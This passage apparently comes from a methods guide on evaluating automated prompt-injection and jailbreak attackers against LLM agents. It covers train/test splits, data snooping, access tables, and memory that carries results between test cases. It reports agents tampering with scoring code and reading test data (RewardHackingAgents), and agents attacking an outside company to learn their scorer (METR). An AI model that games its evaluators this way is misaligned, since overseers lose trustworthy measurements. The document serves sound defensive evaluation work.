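| | Agent Security Bench | OpenClaw-IPI |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out unit | Attacker tool | Family of attack goals |
| Units in training, validation and test | 320 / 40 / 40 | 24 / 3 / 3 |
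| Cases in training, validation and test | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 480 / 60 / 60 |
| Make-up of the training cases | 320 tools × 5 styles of wording | 24 families × 4 user tasks × 5 styles of wording |
| Make-up of the test cases | 40 tools × 5 user tasks | 3 families × 20 user tasks |
| Familiar features in the test | Agent roles and topics | Two of the three runtime tools, and the user tasks |

On Agent Security Bench, SAVOR sorts the attacker tools into topics and keeps separate guidance for each of 19 combinations of agent role and topic. A test case can only use guidance learned from the training tools in its own combination, about 17 on average. SAVOR's average ASR of 80.3% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash is therefore evidence that its guidance extends to new tools of a familiar kind. Hou and colleagues state that separating training tools from test tools does not support a claim about new agents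 or new topics.

On OpenClaw-IPI, SAVOR averaged 82.5% against the same victim, which is evidence that its guidance extends to goals it had not practised. But two of the three runtime tools the agent uses in the test also occur in training, so an attacker that has learned how to make the agent use one of them can reuse that knowledge for a new goal. Hou and colleagues therefore describe the result as generalisation to new objectives within familiar capabilities, and suggest holding out families of tools next.

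The OpenClaw-IPI result is also weak evidence of how SAVOR performs on new user tasks. Training uses one user task from each of four scenarios, and the test uses all five from each, including the one used in training, so 12 of the 60 test cases share a user task with training. The other 48 share user tasks with validation, which covers the same 20 user tasks as the test, and SAVOR uses validation results to choose its guidance. To support a claim about new user tasks, the team would have to keep some tasks out of both training and validation.

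The number of held-out units limits the precision of the result too. OpenClaw-IPI's 60 test cases come from three families, with 20 cases each. An attack that always worked on two families and never on the third would score 66.7%, and another choice of three families could produce a very different score. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

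$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ is the number of cases per held-out unit, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a unit. If $\rho$ were 0.2 on both benchmarks (an invented value), the 200 cases on Agent Security Bench would be worth about 111 independent ones, and the 60 on OpenClaw-IPI about 12.

This affects comparisons between attacks less, because every attack is tested on the same three families and a hard family lowers all the scores. Still, an attack that happens to suit those three would look better than it is. A team could reduce the problem by running the whole experiment ten times with a different three families in the test set each time, so that each of the 30 is tested once. That would take ten times as much training.

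The two benchmarks differ in much more than what was held out. On OpenClaw-IPI, the planted text appears only once, and the agent's instructions warn it that retrieved material may contain malicious commands. The similar averages on the two benchmarks therefore do not show that new goals are as easy for SAVOR as new tools.

### How attacks fared on unseen tasks, models and defences

Hofer and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity directly by sorting their test cases according to what the attack had already encountered. Their 18 training pairs combined three user tasks and two attack goals from each of three environments, while the 80 test pairs combined five user tasks and four goals from each of four. If all the training tasks and goals are also in the test, as their categories suggest, the 80 pairs divide as follows:

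| What the attack had seen in training | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both the user task and the goal | 18 |
| Only one of them | 30 |
| Neither, but the environment was familiar | 12 |
| Neither, and the environment (travel) was new | 20 |

The overall ASR of 45.2% for TAP's reusable attacks against Qwen3-4B therefore includes 18 pairs from training, so only the breakdown shows how well the attacks generalise.

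Averages over victims can hide just as much. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP against only two victims, GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, and its reusable attacks succeeded about 21% of the time on the unseen travel tasks, averaged over victims. The success rate on travel was 0% for GPT-5, so if the two models count equally in the average, it was about 42% for Qwen3-4B.

Even the 0% may reflect harder travel tasks rather than a failure of the attacks to generalise. Against Qwen3-4B, a plain, unoptimised instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in team chat and 20% in banking, but almost never in travel. A better test would also train an attack on travel tasks and compare it with the transferred attack on the same new cases. If both failed against GPT-5, the difficulty of the travel environment would be the more likely explanation.

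Generalisation also depended heavily on the model that wrote the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for attacks tailored to a single case, and from 45.2% to 10.7% for reusable attacks. Poor transfer may therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust victim.

Hofer and colleagues took attacks that the gradient-based method GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. The reusable attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time on the original model and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone claiming that an attack works on "unseen models" therefore needs to specify whether those models come from the same family.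 The size of the drop is less certain, because the team used only 20 task pairs and chose them from cases where the attack had already worked on the original model, which inflates that model's success rate.

The evidence on new defences comes from the experiment in which Hou and colleagues moved SAVOR's memory from one defence, Delimiter, to another, Instructional Prevention. On Agent Security Bench, the transferred memory scored nine points above the strongest competing attack. Hou and colleagues write that it also won on OpenClaw-IPI, but their figures show a tie. They did not test transfer in the opposite direction. Both defences work by changing the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the memory would help against a different type of defence.

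They also report that SAVOR succeeded on the same case under both defences 68.5% of the time on Agent Security Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the victim. This measures consistency rather than transfer, since SAVOR had learned a separate memory under each defence.

### Data snooping in security research

Even after a team has separated its tools or goals correctly, information about the test can reach the attacker in other ways. Arp and colleagues described this problem for security research in general, before most of the current work on language-model agents. They use the term *data snooping* for training a system with data that would not be available in practice, and distinguish three types:

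- *Test snooping* is using the test set before the final evaluation, including in preparatory work such as choosing features or settings.
- *Temporal snooping* is ignoring the order of events, so that a system learns from data that did not yet exist at the time it is supposed to be working.
- *Selective snooping* is cleaning the data with information that would not be available in practice, for instance by removing outliers based on statistics from the training and test sets combined.

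Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the preceding decade at four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper. Data snooping was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. Of the ten pitfalls they looked for, only unrepresentative data was more common, at 90%. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 44% of those who replied neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid, which suggests that many were unsure what it covers.

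The 73% figure does not apply directly to automated attacks on AI systems, because Arp and colleagues selected the papers as representative examples and most of them concern detection or classification. In a newer review, Evertz and colleagues judged leakage to be present or likely in most of the papers they examined, which suggests that the problem has persisted. The two reviews used different criteria, so comparing them cannot show whether leakage has become more or less common.

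### Overlap that remains after a correct split

A common mistake in the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed was to compute word weights or numerical representations of text over the whole dataset before splitting it. Grouping cases by topic can cause the same problem in attack search. SAVOR's topics come from a language model that clusters the tools by name, description and attack goal before any learning starts, and the Agent Security Bench split is balanced by topic. If the clustering included the test tools, SAVOR used information about the whole collection that someone attacking a single unfamiliar tool would not have. No test results are involved, so this is not outcome leakage, and the effect is probably small. A team can avoid it by forming the topics from the training tools alone and then assigning each test tool to the closest topic.

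Near-duplicates are harder to notice when they are in datasets with different names. HiddenLayer lists one public dataset that repackages HackAPrompt and another, with 535,000 rows, that merges several existing collections. A team that trains a filter on one public dataset and tests it on another may be testing it partly on examples it was trained on. Comparing file fingerprints finds exact copies but misses a text in which only the company name has changed. It is safer to record each case's template or original source and split the cases by it.

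Splitting the cases cannot remove their overlap with a model's pretraining data. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so a language model trained later may have been trained on its tasks, its attack goals and published attacks on it. When such a model writes the attacks, it may already have been trained on the test cases, even if its memory file contains none of them. Real attackers also use models trained on much of the internet, but that data is unlikely to include a target company's private documents and internal tools. Success on a public benchmark may therefore overstate success on a private system. This bias matters less when comparing attacks written by the same model, because the model has had the same exposure to the benchmark in every case. Arp and colleagues recommend supplementing well-known datasets with more recent data, and OpenClaw-IPI, which Hou and colleagues built for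 their own study, partly serves this purpose.

Overlap with the defender's training data has the opposite effect and makes attacks look weaker. HiddenLayer warns that once defenders train on public attack datasets, detection rates on those datasets look too high. The company sells protection against such attacks and gives no measurement of the effect, but the mechanism is plausible. This overlap can also distort a comparison between attacks. If a defence has trained on an older published attack but not on a new one, the new attack may succeed more often only because the defence has never seen it. An evaluator should therefore record when each attack became public and when the defence's training data ended.

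Rewording an old attack produces new text but not a new type of attack. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 partly on attacks they had made by rewriting earlier successful ones, including some that their own search methods had found. A fresh attack from one of those methods would therefore still be of a type the model had been trained on. To support a claim that a defence resists unfamiliar types of attack, the evaluator has to keep at least one whole attack method out of the defence's training.

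## Deciding what each part of the attacker may read

A correct split determines which cases the attacker practises on, but it does not stop test results from reaching the attacker afterwards. An automated attacker usually consists of several programs that share a folder, and the test's outcome labels and trajectories often end up there. Evaluators can control this with an *access table*, which lists what each program may read and write during training, validation and the test.

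### Writing the access table

Each component gets a row. An attacker that learns usually has an analyser (which studies past attacks), a strategy writer (which turns the analyser's notes into general guidance), a selector (which picks the guidance for a particular case) and a generator. The judge and the reporter, which computes the final ASR, also need rows, although they belong to the evaluator.

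The table also needs a row for the researchers. If someone reads the failed test runs and then rewords the generator's prompt, test results have reached the attacker even though no program opened a forbidden file. Hou and colleagues address this by freezing SAVOR's prompts, models, output limits and defence settings before the test and treating any later change as a different configuration.

Each cell should name specific items, such as the user task, the attack goal, earlier attack texts, outcome labels, trajectories, success rates over several cases, or the memory. An entry like "case context" is too vague, because a programmer may take it to include the log of the last run.

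The table has to cover what each component writes as well as what it reads, because test results can reach the generator indirectly. Suppose the generator in the office test never opens a trajectory, but the analyser does and saves a note on why the attack on document 12 failed. The generator then reads that note before attacking document 12 again. If the generator's row lists only "notes", it doesn't show that the notes contain test results. The evaluator can find such routes by drawing an arrow from each component to every component that reads what it writes. In a frozen test, no chain of arrows may run from a test label or trajectory to anything that writes or chooses an attack for a test case. The table for an online attacker would allow a chain from the victim's response back to the generator, but only within the same case.

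Hou and colleagues publish three access tables for SAVOR, one organised by type of information, one by component and one by prompt. The table below combines them for the single round of learning that produced SAVOR's reported scores. "Case details" means the user task, the agent's role, and the name and description of the attacker's tool.

| Component | Reads in training | Reads in validation | Reads in the test | Writes |
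|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser | Case details, goals, attack texts and labels; for failed attacks, also an edited trajectory | Does not run | Does not run | Notes on each training case |
| Strategy writer | The analyser's notes | Does not run | Does not run | Three candidate versions of guidance for each type of situation |
| Generator | Does not run | One candidate, case details, attack goal, a generic template | The selector's guidance, case details, attack goal, a generic template | The attack text and a private log |
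| Judge | The victim's run | The victim's run | The victim's run | Outcome labels |
| Winner picker | Does not run | Each candidate's successes | Does not run | The name of the winning candidate |
| Memory editor | Does not run | The winning candidate; in a conflict, also validation success rates | Does not run | The memory, which is then frozen |
| Selector | Does not run | Does not run | The frozen memory, case details, attack goal | Guidance for this case |
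| Reporter | Does not run | Does not run | Outcome labels | The final ASR |

In this design, validation results determine which candidate guidance wins, but the memory editor normally receives only the winning text, without the results. At test time, the selector reads the surviving guidance, and the generator reads what the selector produces from it. Neither prompt contains labels, success rates or trajectories from any phase.

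As an exception, SAVOR can request extra validation runs when two strategies conflict, and the memory editor then receives data on how often each one succeeded. This can change which strategies stay in the memory, but the selector still reads only the strategies, not their scores. Hou and colleagues note that only a run's logs can show whether it used this option.

The table also needs a row for the victim, because some information must be kept from it. SAVOR's generator uses a field that states the attack goal, and the program deletes this field from the tool's record before the victim runs. Otherwise, the victim might comply with the field or become suspicious because of it, and the ASR would no longer measure the effect of the planted text alone.

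### What a label reveals and what a trajectory adds

A test label shows whether an attempt worked. An attacker that can retry the same case can use the label to decide when to stop and which versions to drop. Labels from many cases also show which approaches tend to work on this victim.

A trajectory also shows why an attempt worked or failed, including how the defence behaved. Suppose two attacks on the office assistant fail. In the first, the assistant never opened the supplier's report. In the second, a filter removed the planted text before the assistant could read it. Both attacks are labelled 0, but only the second failure is evidence about the filter. In SAVOR's training runs, the trajectory can include the victim's own account of which retrieved information it decided to act on or ignore, and why.

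*AgentRedBench*, by Dingeto and Leeney (2026) of the software company StackOne, tests agents that use business software such as email and customer databases. After each failure, the attacker receives the judge's written explanation and can try again. In a pilot study, 15 scenarios went to a second or third attempt. In nine of them, the attacker substantially revised its text to address the judge's specific comments. In four, it could only reword the text, because the victim never used the tool that the attack needed. In the other two, the victim never read the planted text. A bare failure label would not have distinguished these situations.

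It is less clear how much the extra detail helps. In a comparison on 96 scenarios, Dingeto and Leeney found that extra attempts alone raised the success rate by 13.6 points, and that adapting to the judge's feedback added another 8.3. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −4 to +21 points, so the feedback may not have helped.

In SAVOR's training phase, the analyser sees trajectories for failed attacks but not for successful ones. Hou and colleagues tested guidance learned from each group separately, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash under the Delimiter defence. SAVOR scored 82.5% on Agent Security Bench and 66.7% on OpenClaw-IPI with guidance from successful attacks only, and 83.5% and 66.7% with guidance from failed attacks only. The trajectories therefore brought no clear advantage here, but the two versions also learned from different cases, so the comparison does not isolate the value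 of a trajectory.

The attacker should not read test trajectories, regardless of these estimates, because a trajectory usually contains the label. For example, a log of the assistant emailing the confidential file reveals that the attack worked. Deleting the "success" field from each record therefore hides very little if the log remains. The judge's explanation also reveals the label, as does a folder in which the program saves only successful attacks.

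Dingeto and Leeney apply a similar ranking when outsiders submit a system or a defence for testing on their private scenarios. They return overall success rates and breakdowns by product family and attack type, and add a verdict for each scenario only if the submitter asks. They never return trajectories, attack texts or the judge's reasoning. They want to stop anyone from reconstructing the scenarios and training on them.

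These levels reveal very different amounts of information. The benchmark has 215 scenarios, so the overall number of successes can take 216 values and carries at most as much information as eight yes/no answers. Separate verdicts of success, partial success or failure could carry as much as $215\log_2 3\approx 341$ yes/no answers, and a full set of trajectories could carry far more. Even the overall rate is a test result, though, and can influence which attack a team reports.

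### When the bar on validation results goes beyond statistics

SAVOR's generator cannot read validation labels or trajectories either. If the validation and test cases are truly disjoint, the accuracy of the test score does not require this restriction. Let $D$ be everything the attacker received from training and validation, and let $\hat x$ be the frozen attack that it produced from $D$. Suppose the evaluator draws the test cases independently of $D$ from the kind of cases that the claim covers. With $S$ as the true success rate and $\hat S_{\text{test}}$ as the rate on the test cases,

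$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\hat S_{\text{test}}(\hat x)\mid D\,]=S(\hat x).$$

This holds however the attacker used $D$. The generator could have read every validation trajectory in full, and the test score would still be right on average, because the attack does not depend on the test cases. The equation can fail if $\hat x$ depends on results from the test cases.

Machine-learning teams often choose a model on the validation cases and then retrain it on the training and validation cases together. An attack team could do the same and might get a stronger attack. Someone who wants to know the worst an attacker could do may reasonably object that SAVOR's rule discards useful evidence.

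One reason to keep the rule is that it preserves the stated threat model. Hou and colleagues describe an attacker who can see inside the victim during training but afterwards sees only whether an attack worked. Such an attacker is like someone who practises on their own copy of the office assistant and then tries finished attacks on a system they cannot inspect. If the generator also learned from validation trajectories, the test score would be accurate for an attacker with more access than the one described.

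The rule also keeps budgets comparable. If the generator also learned from SAVOR's estimated 600 validation runs, the attacker would have 37.5% more runs to learn from beyond the 1,600 in training, and the published ledger would not include them. A competing method without a validation phase would be at a disadvantage not reflected in the totals.

Finally, the rule makes it easier to tell which part of the system produced an improvement. When Hou and colleagues removed the memory editor, SAVOR's ASR fell by 4.0 points on Agent Security Bench (eight of 200 cases) and 3.4 points on OpenClaw-IPI (two of 60). They attribute the difference to how the editor consolidates strategies. But the editor is also the component that can request extra validation results, so if it did so in these runs, part of the gain could come from the additional evidence. They also say that comparisons with matched total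 budgets still need to be done, so it is unclear how much of SAVOR's lead over other methods comes from its design.

The rule protects the test score when validation and test cases overlap, as the user tasks on OpenClaw-IPI do. A generator that read the validation trajectories could learn which files the assistant opens for each task and in what order, then attack the same tasks in the test. The score could still be a fair estimate for new goals on familiar tasks, but it would probably be too high for new tasks.

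Near-copies of test cases in the validation set are worse. Suppose 10 of 60 test cases have a near-copy there, and the attacker, by reading the validation results, turns half of its failures on those 10 into successes. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would then score 63.3% on average.

The same rule protects the score when a team reports its validation figure. Small teams sometimes have no separate test set, and others quote the validation figure in a summary because it is higher. Validation then serves as the test, so its labels and trajectories need the same restrictions as test results. Hou and colleagues avoid this by calling their validation cases development data and reporting success on the test cases. They have not yet measured how much repeated use of the validation cases affects the choice of strategy, and doing so would require another unused set.

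A team may therefore let the generator read validation results if the sets are disjoint and the team reports only the test score. The team should describe this access in the published statement and count the runs as training.

### Telling a model to ignore results, or withholding them

A team can enforce an access table by instruction, for example by writing "do not use success labels" in the model's prompt. It can also enforce the table by construction, which means writing the program so that it never puts the labels where the model can read them.

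Telling a language model to ignore a label in its prompt is a weak safeguard, because the model may use the label anyway and the attack text will rarely show whether it did. If forbidden items are instead kept out of the prompts by construction, an auditor can check for them by searching the saved prompts. Hou and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, state that they exclude forbidden evidence from SAVOR's prompts by construction, and describe several ways of doing so.

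Each component has its own input builder, a piece of code that assembles its prompt from a fixed list of fields. The components do not share a conversation, so a trajectory that the analyser reads does not carry over into the generator's context. SAVOR also separates the two halves of its analyser. The half that studies successes receives no trajectories, and the half that studies failures receives trajectories from which the program has removed the system messages and some later text.

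The program can remove forbidden fields from the data before passing it to the attacker. On OpenClaw-IPI, validation and test records reach the attacker without trajectories, success rates or success labels, and a setting in each record turns off feedback to the generator. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it automatically excludes any field a programmer adds later, such as "judge notes".

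Researchers need detailed logs to find faults, but the attacker should not be able to open the test logs. SAVOR keeps its generation logs in separate directories, and the command that runs the victim never loads them. This is enough when every component is a fixed program with a fixed input. If an agent can browse the disk, the logs need stronger protection, such as file permissions or a separate machine.

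When the generator returns text in the wrong format, SAVOR repeats the request with the same information and does not run the victim in between, so the retry reveals nothing about whether the attack would work. The generator needed three such retries across 400 test cases on Agent Security Bench, 200 under each defence. If all retries fail, SAVOR uses the case's original attack text and flags the record. Retrying after the victim has run would give the attack another chance, so SAVOR counts crashes of the victim's software as failed attacks. This may slightly understate the success rate, but it prevents anyone from rerunning only the cases that failed.

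SAVOR's selector has both kinds of protection. Its prompt forbids it to use outcome feedback, trajectories, success rates or success labels, and the program that builds the prompt leaves all of these out. The instruction is still useful because the program cannot fully keep such information out of the memory, which is free text written by a language model and could mention that one strategy did better than another in validation. The memory editor is instructed to leave rankings and confidence scores out of the final list, which reduces this risk. Any such remark that did get through would concern validation results and would reveal nothing about the test outcomes.

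Free text is the weak point in constructing the generator's prompt. A program can easily delete a field named "label", but it cannot easily detect a test result described in a paragraph of notes. The safest rule is to allow a free-text field into the prompt only if the component that wrote it had no access to test results.

### When the attacker can edit files

SAVOR's components receive their inputs from a fixed program. Some newer attack generators are agents that can run code and edit files, so the evaluator must also control what they can change. An agent that can edit the judge may raise its score without producing a better attack.

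*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied this problem in agents that build machine-learning models for three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit the folder containing each task's scoring code. The study distinguishes tampering, where the agent changes how the program computes or reports the score, from leakage, where the training code reads held-out test data. It compares four access regimes. In those that lock the scorer, a clean copy outside the folder computes the score, so edits to the local copy have no effect.

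A scripted attacker attempted both tampering and leakage in 120 runs per regime with each of two language models. The results were identical for the two models:

| Regime | Scorer locked | Test data locked during training | Successful tampering | Successful leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mutable* | No | No | 100% | 100% |
| *evalhashlock* | Yes | No | 0% | 100% |
| *train_deny* | No | Yes | 100% | 0% |
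| *full_locked* | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Locking the scorer did not stop data leakage, and tampering continued when only the data was locked. The clear-cut percentages are unsurprising because the script always attempted both and each lock was designed to stop only one. The result is still useful because a team that has secured its judge may assume the whole evaluation is secure. In the office example, the team might move the judge to another machine but leave its labels in a folder the generator can read. The judge would then label every attack correctly, but the generator could use those labels to improve its next attack on the same document.

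Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents without a script and asked them only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs, and the study recorded no attempts to read the test data during training. Two agent designs each accounted for half of the runs, so the result could mean that one design tried to change the scoring code every time and the other never did. Both language models were also small and old by current standards. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a current attack agent would do this. The agents may also have read the test data undetected, because the file log could miss reads by separate processes that they started. Atinafu and Cohen suggest stronger isolation at the operating-system level.

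The locks added fairly little running time. With the unscripted agents, locking the scorer increased the median running time by about 25–31%, and locking only the test data increased it by a few per cent. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both locks added about 2%.

Those control runs also show why a team should record who read and changed each file. With nothing locked, the reported score differed from the reference score in seven of 120 runs with one model and four of 120 with the other, although nobody had tampered. Atinafu and Cohen classify such differences as inconclusive unless the logs contain evidence of tampering or leakage.

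The access table should also state whether the attacker may read the scoring rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in a cyber evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how their scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys. A generator that can read a judge's instructions could learn to satisfy the judge without achieving the attack goal. The generator needs to know the goal, as a real attacker would, but it has no legitimate use for the judge's prompt or code.

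*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) goes further and assumes that the attacker has no access to the evaluators for the test goals during training. The attacker trains on other goals with a general-purpose model as judge, and the test measures success differently. An attack model that had only learned the quirks of its training judge would probably do badly on such a test. The precaution matters less for SAVOR on Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the victim calls the attacker's tool, because a generator has much less to exploit in that rule than in a judge that interprets text.

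## Memory that carries results from one test case to the next

Many attack generators keep a memory of earlier cases so that they don't have to start from scratch on each new one. If a generator can still write to that memory during the test, each finished test case becomes a training case for the ones after it. This can happen even when the training and test cases are split correctly and no program opens a forbidden file.

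### Forty new tools that soon stop being new

SAVOR's frozen test on Agent Security Bench has five cases for each of 40 unseen tools. Suppose another team runs the same 200 cases but lets the memory update after each one. After the first case for each tool, the attacker has results from that tool in memory, so only 40 of the 200 cases still involve an unseen tool.

Suppose also that the attack succeeds on 50% of the first cases and 70% of the later ones. The reported ASR is

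$$\frac{40\times 0.50+160\times 0.70}{200}=\frac{20+112}{200}=66\%.$$

The team would publish a 66% success rate on "40 held-out tools", although the attacker's rate on unseen tools is 50%. The 16-point difference is larger than any of SAVOR's leads over its strongest competitor.

With $m$ cases per tool, a success rate of $q_1$ on first cases and $q_+$ on later ones, the general formula is

$$\text{ASR}=q_1+\frac{m-1}{m}\,(q_+-q_1).$$

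With the same two success rates, the excess is 10 points with two cases per tool, 16 with five and 19 with twenty. A team that adds cases per tool to get a more precise estimate therefore overstates success on new tools by more. Shuffling the cases doesn't help, because in any order a tool with five cases has one first case and four later ones.

Even the 50% figure may be too high. By the time the attacker reaches the fortieth tool, its memory holds results from 39 other test tools, and some of what it learned from them may work on any tool.

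### What each kind of memory carries

| What the memory holds | What it can carry to the next test case |
|---|---|
| Successful examples: attack texts that worked, often with the log of the run | A nearly finished attack, if the next case has the same tool or goal |
| Failed attempts: texts that did not work | A list of texts to avoid, which saves attempts |
| Written strategies: general advice in prose | Lessons about the victim or its defence that apply to many tools |
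| Rankings: the success rate of each attack method | A better first choice on every later case |

A stored example of a successful attack helps most on near-copies of the case it came from, but even a ranking of a dozen numbers can change the attacker's choice on every later case. A team that looks for leakage only in cases with repeated tools would probably notice the effect of stored examples but miss that of a ranking.

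Results can also carry over in the generator's context or its model's weights, and clearing the database between cases does not remove them from either. A generator that works through all the test cases in one long conversation has the earlier results in its context. If the program keeps training the generator's model during the test, the results end up in the model's weights.

### Four attackers with memories

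*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that targets AI agents which write and run code. The attacker's memory starts empty and keeps only successful runs, each with its full log, the evaluator's feedback and the attacker's reflection on the attempt. For each new test case, the attacker retrieves the three stored runs that best match the description of the risk, with a small penalty for long runs.

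The main test has 810 cases, 30 for each of 27 types of risk. The attacker started each type with an empty memory and added every success to it before the next case. The memory was therefore never frozen, and only the first case of each type, 27 in all, was certain to be run with an empty memory.

Guo and colleagues also ran all 810 cases in a shuffled order, with and without the memory:

| Victim | One risk type at a time, memory restarted for each | Shuffled, memory kept throughout | Shuffled, no memory |
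|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 72.47% | 70.25% | 61.23% |
| ReAct agent | 75.93% | 77.78% | 68.02% |

With the test cases in shuffled order, carrying over results from earlier cases added 9.0 points against one victim and 9.8 against the other. The strongest competing method reached 59.14% against OpenCodeInterpreter when it could retry up to three times. RedCodeAgent's published lead over that method is 13.3 points, but it would be 2.1 without the memory. Most of the lead therefore comes from earlier test cases, which the competing method could not use. An attacker who can learn between targets would have this advantage in practice too, but the lead is weak evidence that RedCodeAgent writes better attacks for a single unfamiliar case.

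Guo and colleagues conclude that the order of the cases has little impact. Their experiment is a fairly mild test, because in both arrangements the tenth case of any type comes after nine others of the same type. Since the attacker retrieves the most similar runs, it could often draw on much the same examples either way. They also started the memory with 36 successful runs, which produced 70.86% instead of 72.47%. The memory kept growing in that experiment, so the result does not show how a prepared memory would perform if frozen.

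Guo and colleagues tested two commercial coding assistants with attack texts that RedCodeAgent had already optimised in the main experiments. Against Cursor, these texts succeeded 72.72% of the time, compared with 62.60% for the original requests. This is evidence that the texts work on a new victim, but RedCodeAgent had already worked on the same test cases.

AutoRedTeamer (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses its memory mainly to choose among attack methods. It records each method's success rate and cost, the combinations that worked, and similar past cases. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the memory grew during the test. The memory was empty during the first tenth of the requests, and by the last tenth the attacker was choosing a noticeably different mix of methods.

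Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer's ASR was 69% with memory-based selection and 43% without it. PAIR and TAP, which treat each request separately, scored 53% and 66%, so AutoRedTeamer beat them only when it used its memory. Some of the 26-point difference may be legitimate, because the memory also holds performance figures from before the test, when each new method had to pass a check on a subset of HarmBench. But if that subset overlaps with the 240 scored requests, the attacker had results from scored cases before the test began.

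Zhou and colleagues ran each of the ten best combinations separately on HarmBench, because the success rates in the memory might not match the real ones. This was a sensible precaution, since the attacker tries a combination mostly on requests where it seems likely to work. But the new scores are still not held-out results, because the attacker had found those combinations on the same benchmark.

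Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, separate the search from the final score more fully. A language model designs complete attack programs over ten generations. One memory stores failed prompts so that later attackers can avoid them, and another stores successful prompts, which the search uses for variety. Both start empty and grow with each generation. The search uses only the training part of HarmBench, with 16 random requests to compare the three candidates in each generation and 50 to score the winner. Yuan and colleagues then score the best program on a held-out part, with three random seeds.

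This design prevents memory leakage as long as neither memory is updated during the final scoring. The published algorithm updates them during the search, when it first evaluates each candidate. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check that nothing carries over between seeds. If the list of failed prompts carried over, the attacker could skip texts that had already failed on the same requests.

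Yuan and colleagues attribute a drop in queries per success to knowledge passed between generations. Their ablations change the attacking model, the designing model, the starting archive and the number of candidates, so they don't isolate the effect of the memories. The programs also changed between generations, and better programs could also explain the drop.

AutoDAN-Turbo, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a library of written strategies. Zhou and colleagues report that it used 60,000 queries outside the evaluation and between 3 and 258 per request during it, depending on the victim model. For AutoRedTeamer, they report 82 queries outside the evaluation and between 9 and 16 per request during it. The 60,000 queries suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo did most of its learning before scoring, but a query count cannot establish whether the library stayed closed afterwards. A team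 that uses AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline should decide whether the library can change during scoring and report that choice. The counts also understate AutoRedTeamer's preparation, because it kept learning during the evaluation and those queries are counted as part of the test.

### Order and feedback can change the ranking

The best evidence on the effect of task order comes from ordinary agent tasks rather than attacks. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned existing datasets into sequences of tasks. Like a streaming attacker, the agent searches its memory for each task, produces an answer, learns whether the answer was correct, and updates the memory before the next task.

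One experiment compared three memory designs on tasks arranged by difficulty, drawn from two simulated environments, one for household chores and one for science experiments. ExpRecent, as its name suggests, relies on recent experience, ExpRAG retrieves the most similar past tasks, and ReMem also edits and prunes what it has stored.

| Memory design | Science tasks, easy to hard | Science tasks, hard to easy | Average of both environments, easy to hard | Average of both environments, hard to easy |
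|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 48% | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| ExpRAG | 37% | 51% | 57% | 69% |
| ReMem | 63% | 68% | 77% | 81% |

On the science tasks, ExpRecent beats ExpRAG by 11 points when the tasks are sorted by difficulty in one direction and loses by 4 when they are sorted in the other. A researcher who had tried only one order would have reported a clear winner. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on hard tasks transfer better to easy ones than the reverse. Sorting by difficulty is an extreme case, and random orders would probably differ less. Still, benchmark files often list cases by type or source, so an evaluator who runs a file from top to bottom unintentionally chooses an order.

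More feedback can lower an agent's success rate. When the agents stored their failures as well as their successes, ExpRAG's success rate on the household tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 25%, compared with 59% in the main experiment, and ReMem's was 57%, compared with 66%. On the science tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ExpRAG also did worse (27% instead of 46%), but ReMem did better (69% instead of 62%). An open memory could therefore make an attacker look weaker than a frozen one would, particularly if it presents old failures as examples to follow. AgenticRed uses failures differently, as a list of prompts to avoid, and these results provide little evidence about that use.

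Memory also helped more when the tasks in a dataset resembled one another. The correlation between this similarity and ReMem's gain was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though each figure is based on ten datasets at most. Attack benchmarks that combine a few tools, goals and templates are very repetitive, so memory leakage is likely to matter more on them than on more varied benchmarks.

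### Scoring an attacker that is meant to learn

A team that wants to measure learning between cases can declare a streaming attacker and leave its memory open. The score for each case must then come from the memory as it stood before that case. If $M_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous case, $R_t$ is whatever comes back from case $c_t$, and $U$ is the rule for updating the memory, then

$$y_t=y\big(G(M_{t-1},c_t),\,c_t\big),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},c_t,R_t).$$

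The program records $y_t$ before it updates the memory, and does not change the score afterward. If it reruns a failed case after storing the result, the attacker is online as well as streaming. Running cases in parallel also causes a problem, because twenty cases that start together all use the same memory, and the memory available to the next case depends on which of the twenty finished first. The team should either run the cases one at a time or fix the batches in advance and update the memory only between batches.

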